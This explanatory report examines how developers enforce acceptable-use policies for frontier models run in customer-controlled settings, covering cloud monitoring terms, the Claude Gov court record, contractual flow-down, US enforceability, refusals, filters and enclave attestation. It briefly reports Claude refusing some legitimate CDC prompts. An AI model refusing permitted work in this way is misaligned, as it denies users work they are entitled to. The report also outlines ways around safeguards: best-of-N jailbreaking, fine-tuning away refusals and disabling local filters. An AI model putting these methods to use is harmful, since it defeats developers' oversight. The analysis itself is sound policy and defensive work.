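# Enforcing acceptable-use policies on frontier models running in customer-controlled environments

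## Deployments in which the developer cannot see how its model is used

An acceptable-use policy is a developer's list of prohibited uses for its AI model, which the developer makes binding by writing it into a contract or licence. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, typically forbid uses such as designing weapons, breaking into computers, running scams and tracking people without their consent. They enforce these rules mainly by monitoring use. Many customers send their requests to computers run by the developer, which can examine the traffic and cut off an account.

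Other customers use the same models in customer-controlled environments, which are computers, accounts or networks run by a customer or partner. The developer cannot by default read the prompts users type there or the outputs the model returns. A bank may rent the model through a cloud company, a software firm may build it into its own product, and a defence ministry may run it on a network closed to outsiders. The acceptable-use policy still binds these users, but the developer has lost some or all of its means of finding out whether they follow it.

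### The policy and the ordinary enforcement loop

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across them. An acceptable-use policy differs from a model card, which describes a model and its intended uses but is not an enforceable contract. It also differs from a model behaviour policy, which governs the model itself, for instance by setting which requests it should refuse. An acceptable-use policy governs the user, so a user who makes a forbidden request has broken the agreement even if the model complies.

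Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies its *Usage Policy* to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using its apps, businesses connecting their own software, customers who come through cloud companies and resellers, and end users of products that other firms build on Claude. Many of the policy's prohibitions depend on facts that no prompt contains. For example, a user may look for security holes in a system only with the owner's authorisation, but authorised and unauthorised users might type exactly the same words. Someone therefore has to investigate a suspicious case before deciding whether it breaks the policy.

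On the developer's own service, enforcement is a repeating cycle of detection, investigation, and response. Detection relies on classifiers, which are smaller models that score prompts or outputs for signs of prohibited use. Some of Anthropic's safeguards immediately block an answer, though the company tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. After that, automated systems and sometimes people examine what a classifier flagged. If Anthropic then suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or slow down, limit, suspend, or terminate the account.

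Running this loop well takes more than a live view of each request. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slightly altered versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An espionage or extortion campaign may also consist of requests that look harmless individually. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot edit records each time they do. The loop therefore needs a stored record, someone with permission to read it, and control over the account it leads back to, and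 a deployment arrangement can remove any one of these while leaving the others in place.

### Who reads, who adjusts and who can stop the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with an unprotected copy of them can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected region of a processor. Running a model inside an enclave is called confidential serving, and it keeps the prompts, outputs and weights encrypted so that whoever operates the machine cannot read them. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software is running in the enclave. A developer can require an attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so the developer cannot receive reports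 from it or send commands to it.

The table compares six common arrangements. The integrator in the fourth row is a company that builds the model into its own platform and sells that platform to the end user.

| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who can change the safeguards | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, under its own access rules | Developer | Developer |
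| Cloud partner's service | Cloud company, within limits that vary by model and contract; usually not the developer | Developer, for what training put into the model; cloud company, for its filters and monitoring | Cloud company |
| Customer's own cloud account, holding the monitoring records | Customer's reviewers, with automated systems scanning the records | Whoever serves the model: developer or cloud company | Whoever serves the model |
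| Integrator's platform | Integrator, and possibly the company hosting the model for it | Integrator, for its own controls; host and developer, for the rest | Integrator, for one user; host, for the whole platform |
| Classified network | Government and its contractors | Developer can only offer a replacement model, which the government must accept | Government and its contractors |
| Sealed weights on the customer's premises | Customer's own users | Developer, by issuing a new sealed release | Customer; developer only if the software needs renewed permission to run |

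The last row describes a design and assumes that the enclave is not breached. Sealing protects the weights and any filters the developer packaged with them, so the customer cannot quietly remove a filter, but the developer still cannot see the prompts. If the system is also air-gapped, the developer cannot withdraw permission remotely and would have to build in an expiry date beforehand. Ordinary software contracts rely on the customer to carry out the termination. Google Cloud's general terms for software that customers run on their own systems require the customer to stop using it and delete every copy when the agreement ends. A developer with no access to those systems has to trust the customer's word that this happened.

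When people use a model through an integrator's platform, even a developer that hosts the model may see only the integrator's account, which thousands of people can share. The developer could suspend all of them at once, but to stop one person it would need the integrator to identify that person.

### What the cloud companies monitor

Cloud companies are the most common intermediaries, and they have their own acceptable-use policies. In 2024, Klyman doubted that they could enforce developers' rules that were stricter than theirs or simply different, and found little evidence that they had built the means to do so. Amazon Web Services (AWS) alone distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's list of prohibited uses matched each of the other six developers' lists on fewer than 60 percent of categories. Klyman's account is now partly out of date. By late 2026, the large cloud companies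 were monitoring certain powerful models under special terms, in some cases because the developer required it as a condition of access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Bedrock. For most of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, no one reviews the content, and AWS stores nothing if the developer's terms permit it. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are exceptions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer must switch on the "aws_review" setting before using them. AWS then keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, but Anthropic receives none of them. If the customer has chosen zero retention, Bedrock rejects requests to either model with an error.

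InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and tells customers that it shares no content with model providers. So Anthropic still requires that a human reviewer be available, but it no longer does the reviewing. AWS still lets Anthropic decide which Claude customers may have an exemption from retention.

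Google Cloud has three sets of rules. For ordinary models, Google may log a customer's prompts only after classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it may do so for up to 90 days so that authorised employees can assess them. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of accepting the standard online terms are exempt from this logging by default.

A second set of terms applies to what Google calls "Google Frontier Models", currently only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log prompts and responses for these models without waiting for a classifier to flag them, and may process the logs automatically to analyse patterns of use. The logs stay in the customer's environment for up to 30 days. The terms for these models give Google no right of human review. Google can still review flagged prompts from customers on its online terms, under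 a separate clause in those terms, but customers with a Master Agreement are again exempt by default. For them, Google may collect a fuller record of use, but no one at Google may read it. Because Google is both the developer and the host, it has the technical means to investigate, but it has given up that step by contract.

The third set covers powerful models from other developers, which Google calls "Advanced AI". They include every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer scan the logs with automated tools. Authorised Google employees may assess what the tools flag, ask the customer to explain, and suspend access if the behaviour continues or is severe. For the Claude models, Google uses this monitoring to check whether customers follow Anthropic's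 own terms, which is close to what Klyman found missing. Some developers allow approved projects to opt out.

Google's and Anthropic's published terms appear to conflict on whether customer data leaves Google's cloud. Google says customers must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools scan the data there, or one of the pages may be out of date. Customers who need to know should get the answer in writing.

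On its Azure cloud, Microsoft promises that prompts and outputs for the models it hosts as "Azure Direct Models", including OpenAI's, are not available to the models' developers. Microsoft handles enforcement itself. Algorithms look for signs of abuse, an AI model reviews a sample by default, and authorised employees read flagged material where necessary. Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which switches off human review and the storage of prompts and outputs. This option is open only to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. Automated review may still continue as prompts pass through, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer or ask it to turn human review back on.

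For customers who pick Claude from that catalogue, however, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service, either on Azure's machines or on its own. The Fable and Mythos models are available only on Anthropic's machines. Even when the model runs on Azure, Anthropic keeps the classifier scores on its own systems. Anthropic also reviews the content that its safety systems flag, so customers can't reliably tell who can read their prompts from the brand on the invoice.

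Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the newest arrangement, announced in September 2026 for rollout from the autumn. The data used for monitoring can be stored in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. The customer receives the flags and its own staff investigate them, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. The model stays where it was, so its host can still refuse to serve it.

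Alerting the customer should work well against a thief using a bank's credentials or an employee acting against the bank's wishes, since the bank wants to catch both. It helps much less when the customer has itself chosen a use that the policy forbids, because the alert then goes to the people who made that choice.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models for internal business applications with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the usage policy, the real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply to that traffic. But in the meantime Anthropic has no record across many requests, and it had introduced retention because checking requests one by one was not enough. It has accepted that gap for customers it judges eligible, and it can withdraw the exemption.

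### Claude Gov on the US military's systems

In all of these cloud arrangements, a company other than the customer can still refuse to serve the model, but that may not be true on a government's own closed systems. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules while a model is in use. Fifteen rely on commercial technology already in production, but Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and does not wish to cooperate. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of them, but the result is plausible because whoever controls the machines can interfere with what they report.

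The best-documented real case is Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users. The facts come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026, in Anthropic's suit over penalties the government imposed after a dispute about the company's usage restrictions. The Department of Defense, which the parties call the Department of War, had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

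The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene in real time, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards were much more limited. A monitor recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

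The policy was also looser. The department's platform partners had agreed to a version that, as of January 2026, allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described it as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

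Anthropic supplied a model to the department or to a primary defence contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then tested the model with prompts imitating real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and only responded to feedback and requests. The model did not change after approval. Anthropic could not view the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed model. It also could not correct the model by sending an update, as a software company would. It would have to train a new model, which would be tested again, and the department controlled when any new model went into use.

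Suppose an analyst on this system asked Claude Gov to assemble profiles of thousands of Americans from bulk data. The model might refuse because of its training. If it complied, the monitor might record a high score, but the work would continue. No one at Anthropic would see the prompt or the score, so the company would learn of the episode only if someone told it.

Most of the technical detail in this account comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector. The company had a motive to stress its lack of control, because the government had justified the penalties partly by asserting that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. But the department ran the systems and had an equally strong motive to show that Anthropic had such access. It offered no evidence of this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern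 District of California treated the point as conceded. The record is therefore unusually solid on what Anthropic could see and do, but it covers only this deployment, and another developer could negotiate more or less access to a classified network.

Every step of enforcement was weaker for Claude Gov than on Anthropic's own service. The monitor still produced a score, but Anthropic, which wrote the rules, could not read it. Anthropic could not investigate because it had neither the prompts nor a history of requests in which to look for a pattern, and it needed the customer's help to tell a false alarm from a real violation. It could warn the department or a partner, but could not identify on its own the individual user who needed the warning. It could not slow down or limit an account, because the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic had no remote control over the model. Suspension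 and termination were only legal acts. Anthropic could end an agreement or decline to supply the next model, but the installed copy would keep running until the government or its contractor removed it.

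## Use restrictions in contracts and how they reach the end user

When a developer can neither monitor a model nor shut it off, as with Claude Gov, it has to rely mainly on the contract to enforce its acceptable-use policy. The contract can require the customer to follow the policy, hold its own users to it, and delete the model after a breach. But the contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the developer can't enforce it unless someone notices a breach.

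### How a restriction becomes binding

Developers usually list banned uses in a separate policy and add a sentence to the contract requiring the customer to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anthropic's terms for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, published in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, work this way. The practice suits suppliers because they can change a policy on their own, whereas both parties must agree to change a contract, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains.

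Customers' exposure to such changes varies. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, binds its resellers' clients to its policy "as updated by Cohere from time to time", so a use that was allowed at signing may later become a breach. Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, gives customers who run its models themselves 30 days' notice of material changes to its additional terms. If a change would seriously harm a customer, the customer can object and keep the old terms until its current subscription term ends or for 12 months, whichever comes first.

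A developer can also make permission to use the model conditional on obeying the rules, as Cohere does by granting its licence "subject to" the client's compliance. The advantage of a condition comes from copyright. Someone who breaks a promise is liable to the person they made it to, but copying a work outside the terms of a copyright licence may also infringe copyright, and a copyright owner can sue infringers who never signed anything. This helps only if the developer owns a copyright in the model, which is doubtful.

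Large customers may negotiate their own clauses. Klyman pointed out that, as a result, a weapons manufacturer, for example, might hold a private contract allowing what the published policy forbids, while regulators and the public assume that the published policy applies. Anthropic openly reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

In 2024 only seven of the 30 policies that Klyman coded mentioned weapons, and only seven mentioned surveillance. Anthropic's current policy covers both at length. The wording of a ban determines what a developer would later have to prove. A ban on sexually explicit text can be enforced from the text alone, but some bans require more evidence. One clause in Anthropic's policy bans combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties. It applies only if the people profiled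 neither know nor agree and the profiles further another use that the policy prohibits. To enforce it, someone must establish where the data came from, who was to receive the profiles, whether anyone consented and what the profiles were for.

Vaguer wording can make it easier for a customer to dispute an alleged breach. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating content "related to" activities with a high risk of physical harm, and lists "military and warfare" among its examples. Read literally, that could prohibit generating a history lesson about a war.

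### One restriction on its way down the chain

Suppose a software company builds a research tool on Claude, which it accesses through Bedrock. A security consultancy subscribes to the tool, and one of its analysts uses it to profile environmental activists for an oil company without the activists' knowledge. Anthropic's policy forbids this because it bans tracking people's activities and associations without their consent.

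Although the software company pays AWS, it has a direct agreement with Anthropic that requires the company and its users to follow the policy. To bind the consultancy, the software company has to repeat the restriction in its customer contract, a practice called flow-down. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, does something similar. Its *AI Policy* (2026) sets rules for customers, their authorised users and people on free trials, and allows the company to update those rules when restrictions on third-party products change.

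Some developers dictate what their customers' contracts with end users must contain. Microsoft publishes the terms for models from Black Forest Labs, a maker of image generators. A customer that builds one of these models into an application must bind its end users to an enforceable agreement, an acceptable-use policy and a privacy policy. These must protect Black Forest Labs at least as well as the original terms do.

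The restriction can be weakened or lost at several points before it reaches the end user. The software company's lawyers might shorten "without that person's consent" to "unlawful surveillance", which would allow profiling that is legal but unwelcome. They might also copy the policy accurately but miss the next update. A cloud company or reseller may have negotiated looser terms at the start, as the Defense Department's platform partners did for Claude Gov. The oil company, at the end of the chain, receives only the finished profiles. It never agreed to any terms, and a restriction on using a model does not bind someone who only receives the model's output.

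The law supports parts of the chain. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to firms that integrate the models, but does not require anyone to enforce them. California's AI Transparency Act goes further, but only on the labelling of AI-generated output. Developers must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer discovers that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but it has no duty to revoke before then.

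If Anthropic learned of the analyst's work, it could bring a claim against the software company, arguing that the consultancy counts as one of the software company's users. The software company could then sue the consultancy under their own contract, though it might not want to lose a paying client. Anthropic would struggle to sue the consultancy directly unless the consultancy had accepted terms with Anthropic, or at least terms that give Anthropic rights. Anthropic's policy says it covers such end users, but a company cannot bind others to a policy just by naming them in it.

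There are two common ways to close that gap. One is to name the developer as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who can enforce the contract. Black Forest Labs has that status in Microsoft's terms, so it can act against Microsoft's customer. To act against that customer's end users, it would probably need the same status in the agreement those users accepted. The other way is a direct licence. Cohere's Client License Agreement takes effect between Cohere and the client when the client first uses the product, even though the client buys from and pays a reseller. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) create a similar direct agreement with anyone who gets its models through a cloud company or reseller.

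A direct licence still depends on other contracts. Mistral's licence ends automatically if either Mistral's or the customer's agreement with the partner ends. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a procurement lawyer's analysis of the Pentagon's AI deals, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale: when an integrator supplies the model, rights and restrictions may be spread across several contracts, and the developer's agreement with the government may not settle how the model is used.

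### What Cohere and Mistral ask of customers who run their models

Both companies sell models that customers can install on their own machines. Their published terms differ most on whether the acceptable-use policy comes with the model.

| Term | Cohere, clients of resellers | Mistral AI, customers of cloud companies and resellers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Full Usage Policy, as updated | Illegal uses and violations of others' rights; Usage Policy for audio products |
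| Changing the model | Prohibited, including customisation | Allowed where the terms authorise it |
| Developer's access to data | May process inputs to check compliance | None, except data in support requests passed on by the partner |
| Time to correct a breach before termination | 14 days | 30 days |
| Deletion after the licence ends | Within 5 days | Within 7 days |

Cohere's *Usage Policy* covers all of the company's products and services, wherever they run. Clients must not break the policy or permit any user to break it, and Cohere (2026) puts the same duty on customers who buy through cloud marketplaces.

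By contrast, Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers on Mistral's own infrastructure to follow its Usage Policy, but the policy expressly excludes products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. The Usage Policy probably doesn't apply to partner-served products even though their terms prohibit breaking "any of our policies". Applying it would conflict with the exclusion, and would also make the separate clause that applies the policy to audio products, such as voice cloning, unnecessary.

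Under its published terms, Mistral prohibits companies using its hosted service from generating content related to weapons development, but allows companies running the same model on their own servers to do so as long as they break no law or other term. Mistral can add restrictions in an individual order, and perhaps it does for sensitive customers. Still, it seems to have left this restriction out of the self-hosting terms deliberately, since the first principle it lists in its policy is to "be neutral".

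Cohere is again stricter about changes to the model. It bans modification, which it defines to include customisations and derivative works. On its face, this covers fine-tuning (further training on the client's own data). But another clause lists "finetuning or Modifications" as though they were separate, so a client planning to fine-tune should ask Cohere first. Mistral expects some customers to customise its models. It also supplies output filters for certain products and lets customers turn them off, but customers who do so are solely responsible for the outputs. Customers still may not bypass Mistral's other security or moderation mechanisms.

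The clause on data lets Cohere access and process the client's inputs, but not its outputs, for purposes that include making sure the client follows the Usage Policy. This permission is of little use if Cohere never receives the inputs, and Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says that customers who install a model on their own premises have full control over the data and the system. Mistral doesn't claim such permission. Where customers hold the weights, it watermarks each copy so that it can trace a leak, but it tells them that the watermark gives Mistral no access to the copy or their data. The watermark could help identify who leaked a model, but it wouldn't show how anyone had used it.

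Mistral and Cohere both hold the customer responsible for its users. Mistral's customer warrants that its end users will comply, so an employee's violation could put the customer in breach even if no manager knew. Cohere's customer promises not to "permit" violations, which leaves more room to argue about what it knew and could have prevented.

Each company also requires an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses when an outsider brings a claim over the customer's conduct. This would matter if the activists in the example sued the developer, but they won't sue if they never learn of the profiles. Mistral's cap on damages doesn't apply to a breach of its use restrictions, so the customer's liability is in principle unlimited. But Mistral would have to prove its losses, and if a customer secretly profiled strangers, it may have none that a court can easily measure in money.

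Suspension is faster than termination. Cohere can suspend access, or make the reseller do so, once it determines that a client has broken the use restrictions. Mistral can suspend for any breach, and also when continued use could harm anyone. To terminate, each must normally give the customer time to fix the breach. That suits an unpaid bill but fits misuse poorly, because a customer that stops compiling profiles for two weeks still cannot undo the ones it has already handed over.

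### Whether a court would enforce the restriction

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that courts may refuse to enforce many of these terms under US law. Their argument starts with ownership.

US copyright protects what human authors create. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights, the billions of numbers in a model, and Henderson and Lemley think this leaves too little human control for the weights to qualify. The weights are also functional, and copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. Outputs face a similar problem, because the US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without human authorship. The software that runs the weights probably qualifies, but users can replace it. Without copyright in the weights, the developer can't sue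 people who never agreed to the licence for infringement, and can enforce a licence condition only as an ordinary contractual promise.

Even the contractual promise may be unenforceable under a doctrine called preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state law, including contract law, where a state-law claim would in effect recreate copyright. Otherwise a company could use its terms of service to create a monopoly that Congress chose not to grant. American courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit appeals court enforced the licence on a boxed database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, unlike copyright, which binds everyone. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected an attempt by Genius, a lyrics website, to use its terms of service against Google for copying lyrics that Genius did not own. In 2024 Judge Alsup, a federal trial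 judge in California, ruled that X, formerly Twitter, could not use its terms to stop a company from copying and selling public posts.

Henderson and Lemley expect this objection to be strongest against bans on training competing models, since these directly control copying and also restrict competition. A ban on impersonation or disinformation is more likely to survive it because the ban concerns the purpose of a use, which copyright law does not regulate. They still think such "responsible use" terms could fail, especially vague ones. They also do not expect the main federal anti-hacking law to help much, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision excluded people who merely misuse a system they were allowed to enter.

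As of December 2024, developers had suspended accounts for violating use restrictions, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. They had not sued even over fake intimate images, which the licences of many openly available image models forbade. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that made such images.

Much of this argument concerns terms that a company posts on a website or attaches to a model anyone can download. It is weaker for a contract that a bank or ministry negotiated and signed to use a model whose weights are secret. Such a customer clearly agreed to the terms. It also pays, and Henderson and Lemley note that a promise to pay makes preemption less likely under current law. Judge Alsup expressly left aside the case of "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". He did not rule that such contracts are always valid, but his main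 worry, a company imposing its own copyright regime on hundreds of millions of users, hardly arises when two organisations bargain over one deployment. If the restriction concerns purpose, as a surveillance ban does, the developer has a good case.

Preemption has not displaced trade secret law, so a developer that keeps its weights confidential may have a claim if a customer leaks them. Trade secret law is less clearly useful against a customer that keeps the weights confidential but runs them for a forbidden purpose.

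The preemption argument also depends on which country's law governs the contract. Ontario law governs Cohere's agreement, so the US rule that federal law can override state law does not directly apply. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who question whether copyright protects weights in Canada and the EU as well, but an ordinary claim for breach of a signed contract does not depend on copyright.

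According to Henderson and Lemley, the developer of a closed model can respond to a violation without going to court by cutting off the customer's access. The developer usually loses that remedy once the customer holds its own copy of the model. Developers that let customers run closed models themselves therefore often have little more practical control than developers that publish their weights, although their legal claim is stronger.

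### Proving a breach

Outsiders have long had little evidence about how developers enforce their policies, even on the developers' own services. Klyman reported results from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford assessment of ten leading developers. At the time, all ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. When customers run a model themselves, the developer also has little evidence about enforcement.

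If the security consultancy ran a model on its own servers under a signed contract containing the ban on profiles, the ban would bind it directly, and no intermediary could have dropped it. To win in court, the developer would still have to show that an analyst compiled the profiles with this model, that the activists had not consented and that the profiles were meant for the oil company. The consultancy would hold the prompts, the outputs and the correspondence with the client. A court can order the consultancy to produce these records once a case is under way, but the developer first needs specific facts to bring a credible case.

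A supplier also needs information to use remedies short of a lawsuit. Mistral must specify the breach in its notice of termination, and Cohere must determine that a client broke the rules before suspending it on that ground. If either company acted on a guess, it could lose a customer and perhaps face a claim for wrongly withdrawing a product the customer had paid for. Tillipman adds that termination comes too late anyway, because the contested use has already happened. In her view, enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a supplier can keep in place after delivery.

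The contract still has some effect. Klyman argues that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when enforcement is patchy. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate customers may comply just to avoid a long lawsuit. A written ban also gives a compliance officer grounds to refuse a project. It does much less to stop a customer that has decided to break the rule secretly. To catch that customer, the developer needs evidence from a source such as an employee, a victim or records that the contract required the customer to keep and hand over.

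## Refusals, filters and other limits shipped with the model

Besides restricting use by contract, a developer can deliver a model that refuses certain requests or a filter that blocks certain answers. These limits work without monitoring, even on machines the developer has no access to. But they act mostly on the text of a request, and they don't change after delivery until someone replaces them.

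### Limits inside the model

Developers train a model to decline certain requests by rewarding refusals. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy has it and it works without a network connection. A customer that holds unprotected weights can train it away, unlike one that can reach the model only through someone else's interface. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. In a customer-controlled environment, however, the customer may also run that platform.

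An installed model keeps refusing according to the rules it was trained on until the developer trains a successor and the customer accepts it. The Pentagon argued that Claude might "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that a deployed model cannot change by itself. Refusals still go out of date because people find wordings that the training didn't cover, new dangerous methods appear, and the developer revises its policy.

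Trained refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. The CDC studies dangerous pathogens, so it has good reasons to ask questions that a commercial model should refuse to answer for most people. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic had resolved the problem.

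A developer can instead leave a dangerous capability out, for example by removing detailed material on enhancing pathogens from the training data. Users then cannot get that material out of the model by prompting, because the model never learned it. Someone who holds the weights could train the knowledge back in, but that takes more work than removing a refusal because they would need the missing material and enough expertise to choose it. This limit should stay effective longer than a refusal because it doesn't depend on how a user words a request. It weakens if the model can search the web or read documents that a user supplies.

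Leaving capabilities out of a model helps enforce few of the prohibitions in an acceptable-use policy. It can help with biological weapons, but it does almost nothing to prevent surveillance. Profiling activists takes only the ability to read, match names and summarise, and a model without those abilities would be useless to legitimate customers such as banks.

### Filters and locks around the model

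Developers can also supply a classifier that runs beside the model and blocks prompts or outputs that score too high. OpenAI has released classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard that anyone can run. They apply a written policy that the operator supplies with each request, so the operator can easily update or loosen the rules without retraining anything.

OpenAI filters some subjects in two stages in its own products. Small, fast classifiers flag anything that might concern biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then checks it against a detailed set of categories. A customer could run both stages locally, but this would take more computing power.

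Whoever controls the server software can switch off an ordinary filter or change the score at which it blocks. Filters probably go out of date faster than the rest of the system, since people who want to misuse a model keep looking for wordings that get through. A developer can retrain the classifier on its own service when it discovers such a wording, but a local copy improves only when the customer installs an update. The update is at least small, because the customer can replace the classifier without replacing the model, whereas any change to Claude Gov required replacing the model itself.

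Locks on fine-tuning and configuration use software to enforce the kind of ban on modification found in Cohere's contract. The software might accept only weights that the developer has signed, offer no way to train them further, and hide the setting that controls the filter. A lock doesn't need frequent updates, but it prevents the customer from fixing anything it covers, including a filter that blocks too much. It also protects very little if the customer can read the weights, because the customer can load them into software that has no lock.

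### Releasing the weights only to approved software

Attestation can close that gap by making the weights unreadable outside software that the developer has approved. The design combines the enclave and the signed hardware statement described earlier with a key that the developer withholds:

1. The developer builds one package containing the software that runs the model, the filter and the fixed settings, arranged so that every prompt and output passes through the filter. It computes the package's measurement, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the package.
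2. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the package. The decryption key stays in a key service under the developer's control.
3. The customer starts the package in an enclave. The processor measures what it has loaded, and the enclave creates a new pair of keys. The public key can go to anyone, while the private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The key service sends the enclave a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the measurement, the enclave's public key and the random number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
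5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and looks for the measurement on the developer's list of approved packages.
6. If both checks succeed, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can recover the key, and it decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

If the customer removes the filter first, the measurement changes and the key never arrives. Changing a locked setting has the same effect, provided the measurement includes that setting. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which attestation covers each program, the commands that start it and the storage it can reach.

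Researchers have built most of these pieces, though often for other purposes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) send an encrypted model and its key to an enclave once a third party has checked the enclave's measurement, so that an auditor can test the model without seeing it. *EigenAI* (2026) releases the keys that decrypt users' data in a similar way, and splits each key among several servers so that no server can release it alone. Large models need graphics processors, so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes Nvidia hardware that provides this protection and produces its own attestation report.

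The customer's own administrators are a particular difficulty because many enclaves hold a whole virtual machine, and an administrator who can log in to it may be able to read its memory from the inside. *EnclaveX* (2026) is a design meant to protect applications from such administrators, partly by disabling the function that copies out memory. A developer sealing its weights would need something similar, because the administrators work for the customer, whose conduct the filter is supposed to limit.

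A successful check is evidence that a genuine enclave started with the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on the enclave technology, trust in the hardware vendor's attestation system, and how current the list of approved software is. If last year's package is still on the list, a customer can start it and get the key, even if the developer has since found a serious flaw in its filter. Removing the package from the list prevents new starts but does not stop a copy that is already running, unless the software has to renew its permission. On an air-gapped network, the key service must also run inside the network, so its list goes out of date along with the filter.

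Attestation does not prove that the filter is accurate or that the approved software is free of flaws. It also does not give the developer any information about what users ask, or stop a customer from doing forbidden work with a different, unfiltered model.

Enclave-based software may also fail against a customer willing to attack its own hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers such software fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. A bank is unlikely to attack its own processors to get around a filter, but an intelligence service with the machines on its premises might have both the skill and the motive.

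### Attested guardrails built so far

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who offer an AI agent online and want to prove that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks its answers. A public program containing the guardrail runs in an Amazon enclave, and the operator then loads a private agent into it. For each answer, the enclave can produce a signed statement containing the program's measurement and a fingerprint of the question and answer. The user checks the measurement against the public code and the fingerprint against the text on the screen.

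The researchers made 210 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer, and verification caught every one. Producing a statement took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost much more, $0.192 an hour compared with $0.0104, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory.

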